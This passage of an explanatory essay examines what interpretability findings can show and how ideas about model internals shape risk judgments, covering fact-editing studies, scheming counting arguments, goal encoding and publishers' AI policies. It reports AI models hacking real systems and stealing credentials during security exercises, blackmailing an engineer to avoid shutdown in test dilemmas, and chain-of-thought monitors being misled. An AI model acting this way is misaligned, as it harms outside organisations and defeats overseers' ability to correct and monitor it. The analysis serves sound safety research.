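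The method is more systematic than matching familiar phrases, but much of it just keeps track of which items belong together, so it doesn't look like a special part for understanding minds. The main experiments used 80 simple stories that the model already answered correctly, so they explain those successes but can't show how often the model would fail on harder stories. The researchers did find the same mechanism in a second set of stories.

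### When the researchers' own story fails

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that the open model GPT-J could state correctly, and located each one with a method called causal tracing. For the fact that Paris is in France, for example, they would scramble the model's input for "Paris", which made the correct answer much less likely. They would then restore the original activity in a few layers at a time to see where this made "France" likely again.

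Next, they edited the weights in various layers to make the model give a false answer. Edits at layer 6, the usual place for them, achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability. But these edits worked no better for facts that tracing had located near that layer, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

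Tracing had helped inspire these editing methods, so their success had seemed to confirm the account of where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and tracing was still of little use in choosing which layer to edit. They tested short factual prompts on two fairly small models, so larger models might behave differently.

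The result also shows a limit of interventions. Changing a component and getting the desired output proves that the component can control the output, but not that the model normally relies on it or that no other component would have worked as well.

Labels for parts of a network can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in Google's BERT model. A neuron could seem to stand for a single simple concept in one collection of texts and for something else in another. Each collection contained only a narrow range of English sentences, and people found a pattern in whatever range they were given.

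Researchers can also test the same tools on a network that has learned nothing. They often use programs called sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into features, then have a language model describe each feature and score how well the description fits. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that networks with random weights got scores similar to those of trained networks. Even random calculations preserve some of the patterns in text, so a feature with a convincing label may reflect the text rather than anything the network learned.

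Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to correct probe scores for this. The floor is the score that someone could get from simple information in the input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the whole input. The network's share of the available range is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on a different kind of data. The probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less of the information. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the score was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it. Without the floor and ceiling, the lower score would look like a deterioration in the network's representation.

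Garg also re-examined four influential claims about language models, including that they represent geography, truth and the demographics of their users. Some held up, but the input text alone largely explained others.

### What a discovered mechanism justifies

The most careful findings concern a particular model and a particular kind of input. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" because they show that a mechanism operates in at least some cases. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because they could easily have missed it.

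This makes interpretability much better at refuting claims about what models can't do than at supporting them. A single case of a model planning a rhyme refutes the claim that models never plan. But finding that a model adds without carrying does not show that it can't carry, because it may use another mechanism on other problems. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms operating in parallel on almost every prompt they examined.

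Knowing the mechanism can still help an evaluator predict things that a test score does not. If Claude's two routes work as described, and the approximate route is off by more than five while the last digit is right, the answer should usually be wrong by exactly ten. An evaluator could look for sums on which the approximate route is inaccurate and check whether these errors occur. Finding them would support the explanation and identify problems on which Claude is unreliable. It would not establish a limit on what Claude could do with written working or a calculator.

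A mechanism counts as evidence of a ceiling only if researchers can derive a limit from it and then confirm that limit on new tasks. A commenter on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggested using the internal pathways to predict how many dependent steps a model can do before answering, and how much that number drops when the model must first identify the type of problem. With the shuffled cups, for example, if researchers found that the model needs one layer for each shuffle and has only 20 suitable layers, they would predict success up to 20 shuffles and failure beyond that, whatever the prompt. They would also have to check that the model had no shortcut, such as combining several shuffles in one layer.

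If the prediction held, it would establish a limit for that model when it answers immediately. Researchers would have to repeat the test with written reasoning and tools before applying the limit to the product people use. To apply it to future models, they would also need a reason why more training or a larger network could not produce a different method. The proofs about networks with a fixed number of layers give such a reason, but only for answers without written steps.

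## How stories about internals shape judgments of risk

To judge how dangerous a system is, people have to consider what it is connected to, whether its safeguards will hold and what it might pursue. They often answer these questions based on how they imagine the system works inside, and the same idea of its internals can lead one person to underestimate the danger and another to overestimate it.

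### "It only predicts text, so it cannot act"

A language model with nothing attached to it can do harm only through the people who read its output, because text does nothing by itself. Since every language model produces only text, this can seem true of all of them. But when a harness carries out some of the text as commands, the model and harness together can work as what Lin calls a decision-making controller, and the possible damage depends on what the harness is allowed to do. Jason Lemkin lost live data because Replit's agent could run a command to delete a database, which would have been harmless in a chat window.

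Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September 2026, added a fourth. Each incident happened during a security exercise in which the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5, which acts by predicting tokens, published harmful software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

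The incidents do not show that the models had aims of their own. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued goals beyond the task the exercise assigned, or that they tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. A model that pursues an assigned task recklessly can do as much damage as one with a secret motive, but the remedies may differ. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Clearer limits would probably do less to stop a model that had its own reasons for attacking.

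News of "rogue" agents can also lead readers to think more happened than did. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. According to Huamani and Burke's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), an Associated Press report, the agents had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials or changed its data. The evaluation group Transluce separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education site. Reading public information is very different from attempting a break-in, and neither is enough to tell us what the agents were aiming at.

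### Safety training as a removable filter

Some people picture an assistant as a neutral model with a layer of safety on top that anyone could remove. This picture confuses two kinds of safeguard. A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's reply and can block it. A company can switch the filter off without changing the model. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it leaves no separate safety part to remove.

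In the security exercises, as is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that come with Anthropic's released products. Anthropic later found that the filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, and that those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. The models' training had failed to prevent the attacks, but the released products also have filters, which don't come with model weights that anyone can download.

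DeepSeek-R1 had both kinds of safeguard, but running the downloaded model on your own computer removes the company's filters, so any censorship that remains must come from the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues studied this remaining censorship in *R1dacted* (2025). They first looked at an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, largely because they were harmful requests that most models refuse. The researchers therefore collected new prompts, discarded any that at least one of three other models flagged as harmful, and kept the ones that R1 censored, about 10,030 in all.

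R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the other 97.3%, it gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has always belonged to China. Either way, it skipped its usual reasoning. The researchers selected prompts that R1 censored, so the figures don't show how often it censors political questions. But someone who thinks of censorship as a filter would look for blocked replies and miss nearly all of these cases.

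Groups could also partly remove the censorship trained into R1. Lin describes some that fine-tuned the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and others that altered or removed the weights most closely associated with censorship. The resulting models answered political questions more freely and kept most of their ability in other areas.

People who believe in the removable filter are therefore right that outsiders can sometimes undo a trained behaviour with little effort. A developer who releases a model's weights can't count on its trained refusals surviving. But they are wrong to expect a neutral model underneath. The text used in pretraining already had biases and omissions, and the people who edited R1 replaced DeepSeek's choices with their own. Benchmark scores may not show every change the editing caused. With a closed model, outsiders usually can't tell whether a refusal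 came from the weights or from a filter, so they can't judge how easily someone could remove it.

### A goal stored inside the model

Some arguments about scheming AI treat a goal as a separate item in the model, which training has to set correctly. A scheming system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, discusses a "counting argument" for expecting this. According to this argument, only fairly specific goals would lead a system to behave well honestly, but a great many could lead it to fake good behaviour. If training picks among these goals more or less at random, it will probably produce a schemer.

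Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn addition. They took the example of a network trained on 992 sums of numbers with up to four digits. There are 10,000², or 100 million, possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to get all the training problems right while giving any answers at all to the others is

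19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Only one of these is addition. If they were all equally likely, the network would get about one new problem in 19,999 right. But such networks do learn to solve new problems, so the result of training is not a random pick from everything that fits the data.

A defender could answer that goals cause the rest of a system's behaviour, so it may be fair to treat goals as equally likely even though behaviours are not. Belrose and Pope connect this answer to the "goal slot", Carlsmith's term for the way some people talk about schemers, as if one could change the goal in the slot and the rest of the system would smoothly pursue the new one. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a design, because the system would have to keep information that is useful only for goals it doesn't have. They prefer to treat a goal as a description of how a system behaves,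 and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Belrose later explained that the criticism of goal slots was "an argument in the alternative", meaning it matters only if some form of equal counting still holds after the addition example. Belrose also accepted that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Many different settings produce the same simple function, so counting settings favours simple functions and correctly predicts that a network will learn to add. This answers the objection based on addition, but it leaves open whether training favours the goals of schemers, which counting alone can't settle.

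Another reply is that more varied training can expose a wrong habit but may not expose a deliberate deceiver. In one experiment, a program learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. A capable schemer would pass that test, and any other it recognised, because faking good behaviour would serve almost any goal. This is a serious objection to reasoning from networks that do addition. However, it assumes a system that can already plan deception and recognise its situation. The commenter who made it agreed that counting is negligible evidence if such scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

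Carlsmith replied that goals can explain behaviour even if Belrose and Pope are right about slots. When someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, the goal they have in mind helps explain the purchase. If a model reasons about its goals in the same way, those goals also help explain its behaviour rather than merely describe it.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such goals in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model. Each prompt listed two to four steps for a program. The output of 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, indicated which step the model would write next. Three tokens before the code for a step began, a description generated from this output matched the step at least 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the output into an unfinished program in another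 language, the model usually wrote the same step there, in different code.

The researchers propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with what it has already written and works out what remains. It did not seem to store the goal and carry it along. In this kind of network, information has to move up at least one layer each time it passes to a later token. The goal became readable around layer 40 of 64, which leaves room for only 24 such moves, yet the model kept to a step for more than 30 tokens. To test their proposal, the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, and the model wrote the substituted step about 94% of the time.

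Whether this counts as having a goal depends on the definition. Sen Sharma and colleagues found goals in the sense of something represented whenever it causes behaviour, but not in the sense of a single state that persists until the task is done. Their results are evidence against both a simple goal slot and the view that goals are only labels for behaviour. But because the results concern steps that the user had spelled out, they are little evidence about whether training could give a model a lasting aim of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's moves on a grid broadly matched a rough internal map, but warns that there is still no established method for attributing goals to such systems.

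Evidence about training also fits poorly with the idea of a slot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for the behaviour lowered it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment.

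If training simply wrote a goal into a slot, the setting and the reasons in the examples should have mattered less. In one of the tests, Claude misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a different name. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on earlier training documents. But the success of the advice conversations is just as hard to explain if a model learns only a separate habit for each situation.

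The most important of these results for judging risk may be that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. An observer who thought the training had corrected a goal stored in the model would take the better score as evidence that the model was safe in every situation.

### Publishers' rules on AI

Stories about internals also appear in the reasons institutions give for their rules. Lin examined the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA) as they stood on April 1, 2026. For each sentence in the table below, Lin identified a misconception and suggested a better question. The last column turns those questions into possible policy wording.

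| What the policy states | Story behind it, according to Lin | Possible better wording |
|---|---|---|
| APS: text may be linguistically but not scientifically plausible | Models are just autocomplete | Check claims against primary sources, and report the tools used |
| SAGE and APS: some models know only what was published before a certain date | Models give the average of the internet | State whether the system searched current sources, and verify key claims either way |
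| SAGE and APS: a model may reproduce substantial passages from existing sources | Models are lookup tables | Check for copied passages, and credit borrowed ideas and arguments too |
| APA: the organisation running the AI "will likely have access" to what people enter | AI has a single, undivided memory | Enter confidential material only where the terms on storage, access and training permit it |
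| SAGE and APS: AI cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking" | Models understand nothing | Name the tasks that need human judgment, and ask for evidence of reliability on the rest |

Lin's reading is sometimes harsh. SAGE's warning about training dates applies only to "some" models and is true of them. The APA's warning also reasonably describes an ordinary online chatbot, because whatever the user types goes to the provider's servers. It mainly misleads people who run a model on their own computer or have a contract that limits what the provider can keep.

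A rule can also be sound when the reason given for it is wrong. Authors should check AI-generated claims whether the errors come from next-token prediction, an outdated source or a faulty search, and reviewers should protect confidential manuscripts however a chatbot's memory works. Lin agrees that the policies rightly emphasise disclosure, checking citations and confidentiality. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, without relying on any theory of what happens inside a language model.

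The reason for a rule matters more when people have to decide how far the rule extends. An author who worries only about training dates may trust a chatbot with web search, although the search can return a current page that is wrong. After lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted invented cases, some courts issued orders about "AI use" in general, although the danger was fabricated sources.

Better wording may still change little in practice. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. Few authors disclosed using AI, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one.

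### When the explanation changes

If these stories affect judgments of risk, correcting a story should change the judgment. The closest experiments tested something slightly different. Lin cites user studies in which human-like features of an interface changed how people judged accuracy and risk, but these studies changed the interface rather than correcting a belief. Chen and colleagues did explain the mechanism in one of their videos, but they measured how much people relied on a system's answers, not how dangerous people thought it was. A direct test would record people's estimates of a specific danger, correct the beliefs of a randomly chosen half, and record everyone's estimates again.

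Anthropic's two reports on the security exercises document such a change, though not under controlled conditions. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed this.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Researchers had shown individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, to other copies of Mythos 5, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic instead attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured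 continuing the task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Mythos 5's actions were the same in both reports, but the second explanation implies a greater risk. If the model had been honestly mistaken, isolating future exercises from the internet would have solved most of the problem. A model that explains away evidence of harm could be dangerous wherever it has access to real systems. Anthropic added tests for this behaviour before release. The company had also gathered more evidence by September, so the new explanation may not account for all of the change in its judgment.

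Automated monitors can make the same mistake as the July report. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.
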